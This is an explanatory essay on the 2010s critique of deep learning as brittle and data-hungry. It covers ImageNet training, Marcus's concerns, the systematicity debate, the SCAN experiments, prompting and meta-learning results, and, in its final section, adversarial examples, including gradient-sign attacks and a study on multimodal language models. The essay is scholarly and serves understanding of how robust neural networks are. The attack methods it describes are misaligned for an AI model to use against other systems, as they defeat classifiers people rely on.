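# The 2010s critique of deep learning as brittle and data-hungry, and how scaling large language models challenged it

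## What deep learning was in the 2010s, and what its critics said

Deep learning is a way of getting computers to learn tasks from examples, using artificial neural networks with many layers. It became the leading method in artificial intelligence after 2012, first for recognising images and speech, then for translation and game playing. As it spread, a number of researchers argued that it had two serious weaknesses. They said it was data-hungry, because a network needed far more examples than a person to learn the same thing, and brittle, because a network would fail on inputs that differed from its training data in ways a person would barely notice or could easily handle. From 2020 onward, companies built much larger networks that learned to predict text, called large language models (LLMs), and these passed many of the tests the critics had relied on. How much of the critique survives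 depends on exactly what the critics claimed, and understanding their claims requires knowing how networks of the period learned.

### How a network learned in 2012

A neural network performs many simple calculations, arranged in layers. For a photograph, the input is a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters, adds up the results and passes on the sum, usually after replacing a negative sum with zero. The last layer produces one score for each possible answer. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three pioneers of deep learning, compared the weights to knobs that define what the machine does with its input. Training sets the weights automatically.

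The usual example is the network that won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, then at the University of Toronto, described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). The network had about 60 million weights and learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories by training on roughly 1.2 million labelled ones.

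People had to supply those answers. ImageNet's creators took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and ran web searches for pictures of each one. They then showed the pictures to paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), the creators kept only the pictures that a convincing majority of workers accepted as examples of the category. Researchers call this kind of training supervised learning, and the human labour it requires is a large part of what critics meant by data hunger.

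Training also needs a measure of how wrong the network is, called the loss. The ImageNet network turned its 1,000 scores into probabilities that added up to 1, and its loss on a photograph was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct category. An untrained network that gives every category the same probability gives the correct one 0.001, for a loss of about 6.9. If it later gives the correct category a probability of 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.1.

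Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the loss down. For every weight, the computer works out how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight grew by a tiny amount, and then moves the weight a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss for that weight

An algorithm called backpropagation finds all 60 million slopes in one sweep, working backwards from the output. Krizhevsky and colleagues averaged the slopes over 128 photographs at a time, adjusted every weight, and moved on to the next 128. They went through the whole training set about 90 times, which comes to some 840,000 rounds of adjustment and took five to six days on two graphics cards. (Their actual formula also carried over part of the previous step and shrank the weights slightly each time.)

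A network with this many weights can memorise its examples, a failure known as overfitting. Picking one category out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, so the 1.2 million labels supplied about 12 million bits to determine 60 million weights. To reduce overfitting, the Toronto group cut many slightly different patches out of each photograph and mirrored them, which multiplied the training set by 2,048, though the copies resembled one another. They also switched off half the units in two of the layers at random during training, so that no unit could rely on particular others. The design also built in some knowledge about pictures. A convolutional network applies the same small feature detector across the whole image, so it does not have to learn to recognise a cat on the left separately from a cat on the right.

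A network can achieve low loss on the training photographs just by memorising them. The goal is generalisation, meaning good performance on inputs that were not in the training data. Researchers therefore measure performance on a separate test set, which the network never trains on. The 2012 version of ImageNet had 50,000 photographs for checking progress and another 100,000 for the final test. The organisers never published the answers to the final test, so that nobody could tune a network to it.

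By convention, the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton acknowledged in *Deep Learning for AI*, their 2021 Turing Award lecture, that machine learning theorists built this assumption into their mathematics and that it is unrealistic outside the laboratory. Even ImageNet met it only roughly, although its makers tried to repeat their original procedure when they collected later photographs. The training photographs came from several search engines and the validation photographs almost entirely from Flickr, according to *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out that the later photographs were gathered up to three years after the first. A high score on such a test shows that a network can handle more data of the same kind. Critics focused on distribution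 shift, when the data a model meets later differ in kind from its training data, because the test doesn't show how the network will perform then.

### Marcus's ten concerns

The best-known statement of the critique came from Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who had also founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, and sold it to Uber. His paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) appeared on January 2, 2018 and set off a public quarrel among researchers within 72 hours, by the count in Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018). Marcus listed ten concerns about deep learning as it then stood:

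1. It is data hungry. A person who hears that a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21 can use the word at once, while a network needs thousands or millions of examples.
2. It is shallow and transfers poorly. What a network learns in one setting often fails to carry over to a slightly different one.
3. It has no natural way to handle hierarchy, such as clauses nested inside other clauses.
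4. It struggles with open-ended inference, where the answer follows from a text, or from the text plus general knowledge, without appearing in it.
5. It is opaque. Millions of weights carry no labels that a person could read.
6. It makes little use of prior knowledge. A network that learns how towers of blocks fall starts without Newton's laws.
7. It does not inherently distinguish causation from correlation. Height and vocabulary rise together in children, but growing taller teaches nobody words.
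8. It presumes a stable world. The rules of Go stay fixed; politics and economies do not.
9. It works well as an approximation, but people cannot fully trust its answers, because it is easy to fool.
10. It is hard to engineer with, since nobody can guarantee that a component will work on unfamiliar data.

Some of these complaints are about what networks can learn, and others are about what engineers can do with a network once it is trained. But Marcus traced several of them to a single cause.

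Marcus distinguished two ways of generalising, interpolation, which fills in answers between known examples, and extrapolation, which reaches beyond the region those examples cover. If each training example is a point in a space with one dimension for every input number, the whole training set forms a cloud. Marcus claimed that networks answer well inside the cloud and close to it, but break down further out. He had held this view since the late 1990s, when small networks he had trained to copy even numbers failed on odd ones, and he argued that the far bigger networks of 2018 still had no general solution to this problem.

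He traces data hunger, the ease of fooling networks, poor transfer and trouble with open-ended inference to this one limit. A learner that can only fill gaps between examples needs a lot of data to keep those gaps small. A small change to a picture or a game may be trivial to a person and yet move the input outside the range of the examples. Language is harder still because people can produce endless new sentences, so no list of examples comes close to covering them, and a reader constantly has to work out the meaning of something nobody has said before.

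Marcus acknowledged partial fixes. Convolution solves one problem of this type by letting a network recognise an object wherever it appears in the frame. Adding shifted or recoloured copies of the training pictures widens the range of examples the network learns from, though he thought this helped more with pictures than with language.

The other concerns depend less on the claim. A changing world matters because new cases come to differ from the old examples, and Marcus wrote that the engineering trouble follows from all the other problems. Opacity does not depend on the claim at all, because a network could extrapolate perfectly and still be impossible to interpret. Better generalisation would therefore not resolve that complaint.

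Marcus also made a concession in the paper that became more important later. He granted that with infinite data and infinite computing power, there might be little need for any other technique, but objected that real data are never infinite. This leaves two ways for a network to do well where he expected failure. It might learn the underlying rule and so extrapolate after all, which would refute his claim about how networks generalise. Or its training data might grow so broad that few of the questions people ask fall outside their range, which would leave his claim intact but make it matter much less in practice. A correct answer alone does not show which of these has happened.

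### Supplement, not replacement

Marcus wrote that deep learning was unlikely to disappear and should not, that nothing was wrong with its mathematics, and that the field should treat it as "one tool among many". In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, a later essay in Nautilus, he said he did not hate deep learning and expected to use it again.

He mainly wanted to add symbols. An equation such as force equals mass times acceleration gives the right result for any numbers, including ones nobody has tried before, and a line of computer code does the same. He found this kind of extrapolation missing from deep learning. He admitted that older AI programs that used only symbols had often proved brittle too, so he proposed hybrids, called neurosymbolic systems, that use networks for perception and symbols for abstraction and inference. He also urged the field to borrow more from the psychology of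 how children learn and to set harder tests, such as answering open questions about any video and building furniture from instructions.

Marcus considered learning without labels as one remedy, which Hinton and Yann LeCun both favoured. In the version he described, a network is trained to predict the next frame of a video, so the video itself provides the correct answer. He thought this was useful, but expected the resulting systems to still need large amounts of data and lack explicit variables, the placeholders that let a rule apply to anything. The approach that later changed the debate was closely related, but predicted words instead of frames.

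### Transformers, pretraining and scaling

Most language networks of the mid-2010s were recurrent, meaning they processed a sentence one word at a time. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) explains that they were slow because the computation for each word could not start until every earlier word had been processed. Vaswani and colleagues removed this constraint with the transformer, which they introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). For each position in a text, a transformer computes how well it matches the others, converts those scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the others' contents. A word can thus draw directly on another word far away. Because the positions do not have to be processed in order during training, chips can process a long passage in parallel, which made much larger training runs practical.

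Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of unlabelled data. For text, the computer hides part of a passage and the network predicts it. *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021) describes two ways to do this, guessing the next word from the words so far and filling in blanks. The loss works as it did for the ImageNet network, with the hidden word in place of the category. But nobody has to label anything, because the answers come from the text itself, so every word of ordinary writing becomes a training example.

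Krizhevsky and colleagues expected unsupervised pretraining to help but left it out of their 2012 experiments to keep them simple, and LeCun and colleagues reported in 2015 that it had proved necessary only for small data sets. It later became central to language models. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), had 175 billion weights, nearly 3,000 times as many as the 2012 ImageNet network. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), it was pretrained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

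Before GPT-3, developers usually pretrained a model and then fine-tuned it, which meant training it again on labelled examples of a specific task. OpenAI's researchers skipped fine-tuning. They put worked examples into the prompt, typically between 10 and 100, and the model continued the text with no change to its weights. This is called few-shot learning. In the zero-shot version, the prompt contains only an instruction.

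As a result, both halves of the 2010s critique became harder to test. Such a model could be said to need ten examples or 300 billion tokens, depending on whether pretraining counts. The ImageNet researchers knew what was in their training set, but once the training data include a large share of the web, it is no longer obvious which questions lie outside them.

The word "scaling" came to cover four things, and people arguing about it often switch from one to another. The first is more data. The second is larger models. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many weights as its predecessor, GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) names both, along with the computing power used in pretraining.

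That last item belongs to the third sense, more training, which now includes a great deal of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, a person or program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This can improve a model on problems for which nobody has written a solution, as long as a person or program can check the result.

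The fourth sense is more inference-time compute, meaning computing power used while answering, which does not change the model's weights. An early form was chain-of-thought prompting, a 2022 technique that newer versions of *Dive into Deep Learning* describe. The examples in the prompt show the intermediate steps as well as the answer, and the model then writes out its own steps. Later models learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length without such examples.

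The scaling hypothesis is the view that enlarging existing kinds of network, with more data and computing power, is enough for broad intelligence. The strength of this claim depends on which kinds of scaling it includes. Suppose a model fails a test after pretraining but passes it after reinforcement learning and a long stretch of written reasoning. More computing power has helped, but the result does not show that a bigger pretrained model would have passed by itself.

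## Can a neural network learn a general rule? Theory and controlled experiments

To find out whether a network has learned a rule or is only filling gaps between familiar examples, researchers can invent a small task, choose every training example, and test the network on cases they know it has never seen. Most of these experiments measure systematic generalisation, the ability to apply a learned rule to new combinations of familiar parts. They grew out of an argument about the human mind that predates deep learning.

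### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In the 1980s a growing number of psychologists used neural networks as models of the mind, an approach known as connectionism. The cognitive scientists Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to this approach in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They pointed out that any native English speaker who knows how to say that John loves the girl also knows how to say that the girl loves John. They called this property systematicity. A tourist with a phrase book might know how to say only one of these, because it is possible to memorise one sentence without the other.

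Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by saying that sentences have reusable parts. Suppose a speaker's grammar allows any noun phrase, followed by a transitive verb, followed by any noun phrase. If "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases and "loves" is a transitive verb, the grammar yields four sentences, including "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl". If each word means roughly the same thing wherever it appears, anyone who understands one of the four can understand them all. Fodor and Pylyshyn then made the same argument about thoughts. They argued that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so thoughts must have reusable parts too. They called this system of thoughts a language of thought.

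A neural network need not have such parts. It might represent the thought that John loves the girl by switching on three units, one for John-as-lover, one for loving and one for the-girl-as-loved. The thought that the girl loves John would need separate units for the-girl-as-lover and John-as-loved, so a network could represent one thought without being able to represent the other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that engineers could wire a network to run a symbolic system, much as transistors run a program. *Systematicity redux* spells out the dilemma this left for connectionists. If networks cannot explain systematicity, they are an inadequate theory of the mind, and if they explain it by implementing a language of thought, they are not an alternative to one.

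Some connectionists accepted the challenge. Paul Smolensky proposed that a network could join a role to whatever fills it by multiplying two lists of numbers. *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of Marcus's book *The Algebraic Mind*, gives an example in which John is (1, 1, 0) and the role of agent is (0, 1, 1). Multiplying each number in the first list by each number in the second gives a three-by-three grid with the rows 0 1 1, 0 1 1 and 0 0 0. If John is the one being loved, the same list for John combines with a different list for the role. This makes John a reusable part, although the designer has built that structure in.

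So a network that merely behaves systematically would not refute the 1988 argument. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a language with just four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A network could store them as a list and get every one right, but the list would not explain why all speakers have exactly these four and never just three. They add that symbolic systems are systematic only by default. A programmer could write a grammar that bars b from the first position, but that would take an extra rule.

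Many researchers nevertheless took the argument as a prediction about performance. *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning* treats it as a claim that networks "as they are commonly constructed and trained" cannot be systematic, which an experiment can test.

### Why the network outputs 14 for 15

Marcus (1998) ran such an experiment in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* with a very simple rule, the identity function, whose output is a copy of its input. His network had ten input units and ten output units, one for each digit of a binary number, with ten hidden units in between. The network copied all 1,024 possible numbers correctly when it was trained on all of them. But when Marcus trained it only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, it failed on the odd ones. For example, given ten 1s, it produced nine 1s and a 0. Changing the number of hidden units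 or layers, the size of the training steps or the order of the examples did not help.

*Relations between Variables* has a version with four digits:

| Input | Correct output | |
|---|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 | training |
| 0100 | 0100 | training |
| 1110 | 1110 | training |
| 0000 | 0000 | training |
| 1111 | ? | test |

People almost always answer 1111, which is 15. The network generally outputs 1110, which is 14.

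The cause lies in how backpropagation adjusts the weights leading into an output unit. For the weight from a hidden unit to an output unit, the rule is:

change in weight = learning rate × error signal × activation of the hidden unit

error signal = (target − output) × output × (1 − output)

All activations in this kind of network lie between 0 and 1. The last output unit has a target of 0 for every even number, so the first factor, 0 minus the output, is always negative, and the other factors are positive. Every training example therefore lowers the weights into this unit. If its output starts at 0.5, the error signal is −0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or −0.125. Once the output has fallen to 0.1, the signal is only −0.009, and the unit settles close to 0.

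The other three output units learn to copy their digits, but the formula for the last unit contains no term for their targets or errors. They can affect it only through the hidden units they share, and Marcus found that this was not enough. The weights from the last input unit don't learn either. The change in a weight is also proportional to the activation of the unit it comes from, and the last input unit is 0 throughout training, so its weights keep their random starting values. When the network is given 1111, the final digit enters through these untrained weights, and the last output unit has been trained only to output 0.

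This analysis makes Marcus's distinction between interpolation and extrapolation precise. An input lies inside what he called the training space if each of its digits appeared in the same position in at least one training example. The number 0110 meets this condition even though it is not in the table, and a network can often handle such inputs. The number 1111 lies outside the space because no training example ended in 1.

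Marcus limited his claim to what networks learn. He agreed that they could represent copying, with each input digit connected to the matching output. If a single unit held the whole number, one weight of 1.0 would copy odd and even numbers alike. He also conceded that 14 was a mathematically reasonable answer, since the last digit had been 0 in every training example.

His proof applies to networks that train each weight independently. A network that used one set of weights for all four digits, as convolutional networks do across an image, would learn to copy the first three digits and apply the same rule to the last. The experiment therefore rules out a particular combination of design, encoding, learning rule and data, but not neural networks in general.

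Jeff Elman, a cognitive scientist whose sentence-predicting network was among Marcus's targets, thought the failure was unimportant. In *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* (1998), he compared it to that of a cat raised without ever seeing horizontal stripes, which fails to develop neurons that respond to them. He thought it was more interesting to ask whether a network could use a familiar word in a new position. He trained one on 1,000 sentences in which "boy" was never the object of a verb. Early in training, the network did not predict "boy" after "the girl talks to". After 10,000 training trials it did, because "boy" had appeared in many of the same places as "Sue", "Bob" and other words for people.

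Marcus answered that predicting a plausible word is different from applying a rule that gives every new input its own new output. After training on sentences such as "a rose is a rose", a network of the kind Elman used did not complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket". Marcus also argued that the network did not fail simply because a feature was missing from its training. He trained another network to invert all 16 four-digit binary numbers, turning each 1 into a 0 and each 0 into a 1, and to copy only the even ones. This training included both values of the last digit, yet the network still could not copy 1111. Elman had shown that networks can use similarity between words to generalize well beyond their examples, but copying a new item requires a different ability.

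### SCAN

These networks had a few dozen units. Twenty years later, Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, asked whether the much more capable networks then used for machine translation had the same weakness. They created SCAN, a language in which a network has to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. It has 13 words, 6 actions and 20,910 possible commands.

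The rules are simple. "Left" adds a left turn before an action, "opposite left" adds two, and "around left" repeats the turn and the action four times to complete a circle. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat whatever they apply to. "And" keeps two parts in order, while "after" swaps them. The command "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" works out like this:

- "Jump around left" is a left turn and a jump, four times over, which makes 8 actions.
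- "Twice" makes that 16.
- "Walk opposite right" is two right turns and a walk, or 3 actions.
- "Thrice" makes that 9.
- "And" puts the 9 after the 16, for a total of 25.

Lake and Baroni trained 180 configurations of recurrent network, each on 100,000 presentations of commands paired with their correct actions. They split the commands into training and test sets in four ways.

| Split | Training commands | Test commands | Best accuracy |
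|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of all commands | the other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | those needing up to 22 actions | those needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | "turn left" alone, plus all commands without it | longer commands containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | "jump" alone, plus all commands without it | longer commands containing "jump" | 1.2% |

On the random split, the networks reached about 93% accuracy after training on only 4% of the commands. The failures came when the test commands differed systematically from the training commands. Part of the problem on the length split was ending the output at the right point. When Lake and Baroni supplied the correct length, the best network's accuracy rose to 60.2%, but it still got most of the longest sequences wrong.

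The contrast between "turn left" and "jump" recalls Marcus's output unit. A network that has seen "turn left" only by itself has still produced left turns for many other commands, such as "walk left" and "run around left", but it has produced a jump only in response to the single word "jump". Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks could not extract rules such as "to do x twice, do x and then do x again", where x can be anything. In Nautilus that December, Marcus cited their work as evidence that the results of his 1998 experiments still held.

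One network that did well on the "turn left" split still made a mistake that nobody who understood the words would make. It could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

### What a SCAN score measures

Baroni co-wrote one of the first criticisms of the test, *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings et al., 2018). It points out that a network can translate most of a SCAN command piece by piece, moving a pointer along the words, without tracking what it has already produced. To check this, the researchers removed the connections that feed a network's previous output back into it. The simplified networks still scored 100% on the random split, and one reached 92% on "turn left".

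They then created a reversed task, NACS, in which networks had to recover a command from its actions. This is harder because a choice early in the command limits what can come later. On the random split, one of the cut-down networks fell from 100% on SCAN to about 51% on NACS. They concluded that a high score on SCAN does not necessarily show strong generalisation.

Their results also weakened the evidence from low scores. Lake and Baroni had trained every network for a fixed number of steps, whereas Bastings and colleagues stopped when performance on a separate set of examples was best. With this change and a different network setup, their best score on "jump" was 12.5%. Adding one longer "jump" command to the training set raised one network's score from under 1% to about 71%, while Lake and Baroni's best network had reached 38.3% with eight such commands. Much of the failure on "jump" therefore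 came from how little the networks could learn about the new word from the training set. However, scores on the length split hardly improved, and no network scored above 1% on the reversed "jump" test.

The "jump" split may not be a fair test of combining words. Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, acknowledged that it arguably measures how quickly a network can work out what sort of word "jump" is. They therefore used only words the network knew well. In one test, they withheld from training every command in which "around right" applied to an action, but kept "around left" and other uses of "right". Accuracy was 2.46%. When they withheld only "jump around right" and kept "around right" with other actions, such as "walk around right", accuracy was 98.43%.

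This is better evidence than the original experiment that the network had not learned the rule, because it involved no new words. The network could extend a whole phrase from one verb to another, but it did not assemble the phrase from its parts. It also improved gradually as the researchers added examples of "look around right", reaching about 70% with 64 of them, while someone who had grasped the rule would not need that many.

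### Taking a language model through SCAN step by step

Large language models did no better at first. OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a member of the GPT-3 family, scored 16.7% on the length split with ordinary few-shot prompting. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) raised this score to 99.7% with a different kind of prompt.

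Least-to-most prompting has two stages. In the first, the prompt gives the model eight examples of breaking a long command into shorter ones. In the second, the prompt gives 14 examples of translating commands into actions, and the model translates the pieces in order, with each answer added to the prompt for the next. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) illustrates this with "look around right thrice and walk twice". The model lists the pieces "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It translates "look right" as a right turn and a look, uses that to translate "look around right", and continues until it has the full sequence of 26 actions.

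The gain came from breaking up the commands. When Zhou and colleagues skipped that stage and used chain-of-thought prompting with the same 14 examples and their explanations, the model scored 16.2%. The model is also unlikely to have memorised SCAN from the web, since ordinary prompting should then have worked too.

Still, the model had a great deal of help. People devised the decomposition method and chose the 14 examples to cover the meaning of every kind of SCAN command, so the model did not have to discover the rules from a large number of examples, as Lake and Baroni's networks had to. It also wrote repetitions in shorthand, such as "LOOK" * 2, which a small program expanded, so it did not have to write out 48 actions one by one. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could do the expansion itself with 99.7% accuracy when shown how. Whether a language model with a program attached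 counts as neurosymbolic is a separate dispute. The model had also seen "jump" in ordinary English during pretraining, so the verb was not new to it.

The experiment does show that a network can apply rules to longer cases than those in its examples. This is clearer in a second task from the paper, in which the model had to join the last letters of a list of words, so that "think, machine" gives "ke". Its examples were one list of two words and one of three. Ordinary prompting never worked on longer lists. With least-to-most prompting, accuracy was 94% for four words and 74% for twelve. An error rate of 2 to 3 percent for each added word would produce about that decline, and most of the mistakes were dropped or doubled letters. The model therefore seems to have learned the rule but made occasional errors in applying it.

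Least-to-most prompting also worked better with more capable models. On SCAN's length split, code-davinci-001 scored 60.7% with this method, while its successor scored 99.7%.

### Training on many small languages

In 2018, Lake and Baroni had suggested another remedy, training a network on many different learning problems with similar rules in the hope that it would learn how to learn them. They tried this with a standard transformer in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) and announced that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

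Each training item used a new miniature language. Four made-up words stood for coloured discs and three others for operations on them. For instance, "fep" might mean a red disc and "blicket" might mean "repeat the previous disc three times", so that "fep blicket" meant three red discs. The input was a set of worked examples followed by a question. One colour word appeared only by itself in the examples, as "jump" had in SCAN, and the question combined it with an operation. Because the words changed meaning from one language to the next, the network could not memorise them and had to infer their meanings from the examples.

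Human volunteers did the same task without any special training, and the network performed about as well as they did. According to a New York University press release by Devitt, both did better than ChatGPT and GPT-4, though that comparison dates from 2023 and is weak evidence about later models. Baroni writes in *Can neural networks learn fast, like children do?*, on the ICREA website, that a network trained this way that knows "twice" can immediately understand "to tiktok twice" when it encounters the new verb "to tiktok".

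Two later papers disputed the larger claim. Woydt and Wüst (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, argued that such networks manage these tasks, if at all, only under a very narrow version of meta-learning. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the 2023 model and found that it performed poorly on rules even slightly different from those in its training. The training languages had exactly three operations each, and an operation could produce at most eight discs, so the possible rules included "repeat five times" but not "repeat nine times". The model also behaved unsystematically on many problems of the kind it had trained on.

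If these criticisms are right, meta-learning moved the boundary that Marcus described but did not remove it. The network could handle a word it had never seen combined with anything, because it had practised on thousands of similar situations, but it could still fail on an unfamiliar kind of rule. This is progress, since the new word caused the failure in SCAN, but it falls short of the free use of rules that Lake and Baroni attributed to people in 2018.

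### Whether scale is enough

None of this work tested whether a network becomes systematic just by being made larger. Early results with language models were mixed. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) summarises a 2022 study by Qiu and colleagues in which models had to turn sentences with new structures into formal representations of their meaning. After fine-tuning, larger models did no better than smaller ones and sometimes did worse. Models that learned from examples in the prompt did improve with size, but smaller fine-tuned models still beat them.

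Later experiments suggest that the variety of the training data matters at least as much as the amount. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained image networks on some combinations of features and tested them on others. Accuracy fell by 27% to 95% on the unseen combinations. Adding new combinations to the training data helped, while adding more pictures of the same combinations did not solve the problem. Similarly, Loula and colleagues found on SCAN that training on one more verb with "around right" was enough for the network to extend the phrase to other verbs.

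Network size alone made no noticeable difference to generalisation in *COGITAO* (2025), which used puzzles made by combining transformations of a grid. But the networks had only 1 million to 25 million weights, and GPT-3 had 7,000 times as many as the largest of them, so the result doesn't show whether the same is true at the scale of a commercial language model. The paper cites 2025 work by Redhardt and colleagues suggesting that larger models do generalise better.

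*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) comes closer, with pretrained models of 4, 8 and 32 billion weights. The researchers trained them further on one-step problems and tested them on problems that needed two steps. Even with 64 attempts at each problem, no model solved more than 2.2%. Adding randomly chosen two-step examples to the training did not help. With 100 two-step examples chosen so that no one-step shortcut would give the same result, the models solved 17%, 18% and 25%, from smallest to largest. Performance dropped steadily as the researchers replaced more of the 100 with examples that allowed a shortcut.

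In this experiment, the larger model benefited more from good examples but could not make up for their absence. This is evidence against the view that scale alone produces systematic generalisation, at least in this stage of training. It is weaker evidence against scaling in practice, because companies that enlarge their models also broaden their data, which are then more likely to contain good examples.

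### What the design rules out and what the training left out

Most of the low scores on SCAN turned out to reflect a particular training procedure rather than the limits of neural networks. In several cases the result changed completely while the network's design stayed the same. One extra example raised a recurrent network's score on "jump" from under 1% to 71%, and a different prompt raised a language model's score from 16.7% to 99.7% with the same weights. Marcus's proof is the exception, because it shows that certain networks could not learn to copy odd numbers after training only on even ones, however long they trained. But the proof depends on each digit having its own separately trained weights.

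Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed that nothing about a neural network guarantees that it will behave systematically. These results support that claim, because the same design can score almost anything between 0 and 100%, depending on its examples and prompts. The results also show that a network can behave systematically, which Fodor and Pylyshyn did not deny. By contrast, a conventional program containing SCAN's rules would handle "jump" as soon as someone added the word to its dictionary. Without such a guarantee, engineers have to test a network on each new kind of combination.

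The results are weaker evidence on whether the human mind needs built-in symbols. People may be systematic because they have had a lot of varied practice, as the network in the 2023 study had. Goodale and Mascarenhas think it more natural to suppose that people already think systematically, because the volunteers needed no special training. But the volunteers were adults who had been combining words all their lives, so comparing them with the network cannot settle the question.

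Infants are a better test. *Relations between Variables* describes an experiment in which Marcus and his colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of made-up sentences with a fixed pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li". The infants then heard entirely new syllables and paid more attention when these broke the pattern ("wo fe fe") than when they followed it ("wo fe wo"). Marcus took this as evidence that people generalise abstract patterns very early and without instruction. Elman replied that infants bring a much richer experience of sound to such an experiment than any network of the time, so syllables that are new in the laboratory still have familiar features. The infants might have learned the skill in seven months of listening, or they might have had it from the start.

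## Adversarial examples: tests with deliberately chosen worst-case inputs

SCAN and the copying experiments tested networks on inputs that deliberately differed from their training examples. An adversarial test instead starts from an input that a network already gets right and searches for a nearly identical one that it gets wrong, called an adversarial example. People found such examples easily, which supported Marcus's ninth concern, that networks are easy to fool.

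### Searching for the nearest mistake

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found adversarial examples for every network they studied, including the ImageNet network of 2012. They kept the trained weights fixed and searched for the smallest change to an image's pixels that would produce a wrong answer of their choice. In one batch of photographs, the ImageNet network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. The pixels had typically changed by less than two steps on a digital photograph's 255-step brightness scale, which is very hard to see.

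Random changes did far less harm than deliberately chosen ones. A small network that normally misread about 1.5% of handwritten digits misread all of them after deliberately chosen changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise about 16 times as strong made the digits barely readable to a person, but the network still labeled half of them correctly.

The same alterations often worked on other networks. Digits altered to fool one small network also fooled a second network with different layer sizes 20% of the time, while stronger random noise never fooled it. A good share of the altered digits also fooled networks trained on the other half of the data. The cause therefore could not be specific to one network or one training set.

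This result does not fit easily with Marcus's view that networks answer well on inputs within or close to the range of their training examples, because the digits in the experiment were training examples with very small changes. One possible reply is that real images occupy only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values, so even a tiny step off the sheet produces an image unlike those the network was trained on. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found some support for this in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. When they added random noise to attacked images, a network's internal representation of them moved back towards that of the originals, whereas the same noise barely changed its representation of ordinary images.

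### Many small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like simple weighted sums. Earlier explanations had blamed the networks' nonlinear behaviour.

Take a classifier that multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker may change each number by at most a small amount, ε. The most damaging choice is to raise every number that has a positive weight by ε and lower every number that has a negative one, which means adding ε · sign(w) to the input. Every change then pushes the output the same way:

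shift = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × average weight size × n

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If ε is 0.007 and the average weight size is 0.01, the shift is 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. In a classifier that turns scores into probabilities as the ImageNet network did, raising one category's score by 10.5 multiplies its odds against any other category by more than 30,000.

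The formula also explains why random noise has so little effect. If each number moves by 0.007 in a random direction, most of the changes to the total cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of n. If every weight is 0.01 in size, the typical shift is about 0.03.

Many units in a deep network pass positive totals on unchanged, because that makes training easier, though the network as a whole is not a weighted sum. To test whether this was enough to make networks vulnerable, Goodfellow and his co-authors treated the network as linear around each picture. They computed the slope of the loss for each pixel, then moved the pixel by ε in the direction that raised the loss. One step with an ε of 0.007 changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network. With an ε of 0.25, a digit-reading network misread 89.4% of the altered digits. Such a crude method should not work so well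 on a highly nonlinear function.

A recent proof suggests that this weakness can exist before training. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) showed that a single small step flips the yes-or-no answer of a convolutional network with random weights with a probability of at least 95%. The step's size relative to the input's magnitude shrinks as one over the square root of n, the number of input values, which is essentially the smallest change that could work. The proof covers only untrained networks with a certain structure, so training might still remove the weakness.

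### Real patterns that people do not see

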